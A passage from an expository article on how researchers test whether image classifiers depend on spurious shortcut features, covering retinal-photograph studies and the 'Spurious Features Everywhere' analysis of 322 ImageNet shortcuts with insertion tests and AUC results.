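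But these tests compared men's eyes with women's eyes and never changed an image, so they show only that the classes differ in ways the network could have used. To find out whether it did use them, one would lighten the area around the optic disc in men's photographs, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the male score falls.

Korot, Pontikos, Liu and colleagues (2021) report a result similar to a removal test, except that disease, not editing, changed the region. Their own network for the same task was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea, and they infer that the fovea matters to its predictions. The images are real, so no removed region had to be filled in. But disease changes more than one spot, and patients with a diseased fovea may also differ in age or in the quality of their photographs. Eyes with a disease elsewhere in the retina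 would be a suitable control.

Such follow-up is still far from routine. The review *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* (2026) notes that several studies didn't formally check whether the highlighted regions corresponded to meaningful damage, and calls for tests with altered images.

### Shortcuts across all of ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, show that the whole process is feasible for a thousand classes. They applied principal component analysis to the values in a network's last layer before the class scores to find the main ways in which the training images of a class differ. One component for "hummingbird" corresponded to red bird feeders, which are fully visible in about 15% of that class's training images.

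A person then reviewed ten components for each class. For each component, the reviewer saw the five training images that activated it most, an artificial image that maximised it, and Grad-CAM maps of all six. The reviewer marked a component as a shortcut if the images consistently showed something other than the class object and the heat was mainly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the choices, 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained.

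Neuhaus and colleagues then ran an insertion test without pasting anything. They searched nine million photographs for ones that contain the shortcut but not the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. Networks classified such feeders as hummingbirds, even when a bee was sitting on one and "bee" was an available class. Networks also classified graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas and fountains as fireboats. These photographs have no fill or cut edges, so the usual objection to edited images doesn't apply.

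For each of 100 shortcuts, they collected 75 such photographs and calculated a network's AUC for separating them from genuine images of the class. The network used for the search averaged 0.63. Others trained only on the standard ImageNet images scored up to 0.88, and versions trained first on a larger collection, with separate classes for feeders and flags, reached about 0.92. The shortcuts thus also affected networks that were not used to find them, which suggests that they come largely from the training images.

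The photographs aren't a random sample, because a picture was included only if at least two of four networks made the mistake on it. The scores are useful for comparing networks, but they don't measure how often a feeder in someone's garden would cause the mistake.

Salient ImageNet, the project in which crowd workers judged visualisations of neurons, lists more shortcuts, 630 in 357 classes. It used looser criteria and didn't require a feature to be able to trigger the prediction on its own. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that adding noise to its supposedly spurious regions and to the objects themselves made no significant difference to the networks' performance, so it isn't clear how many of the 630 do any harm.

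They also intervened inside the network, deleting each shortcut's positive contribution to the class score and leaving everything else unchanged. The original network's average AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy came from test images where the object was hardly visible, such as ice hockey scenes without a visible puck, which the network had classified correctly only because of the shortcut.
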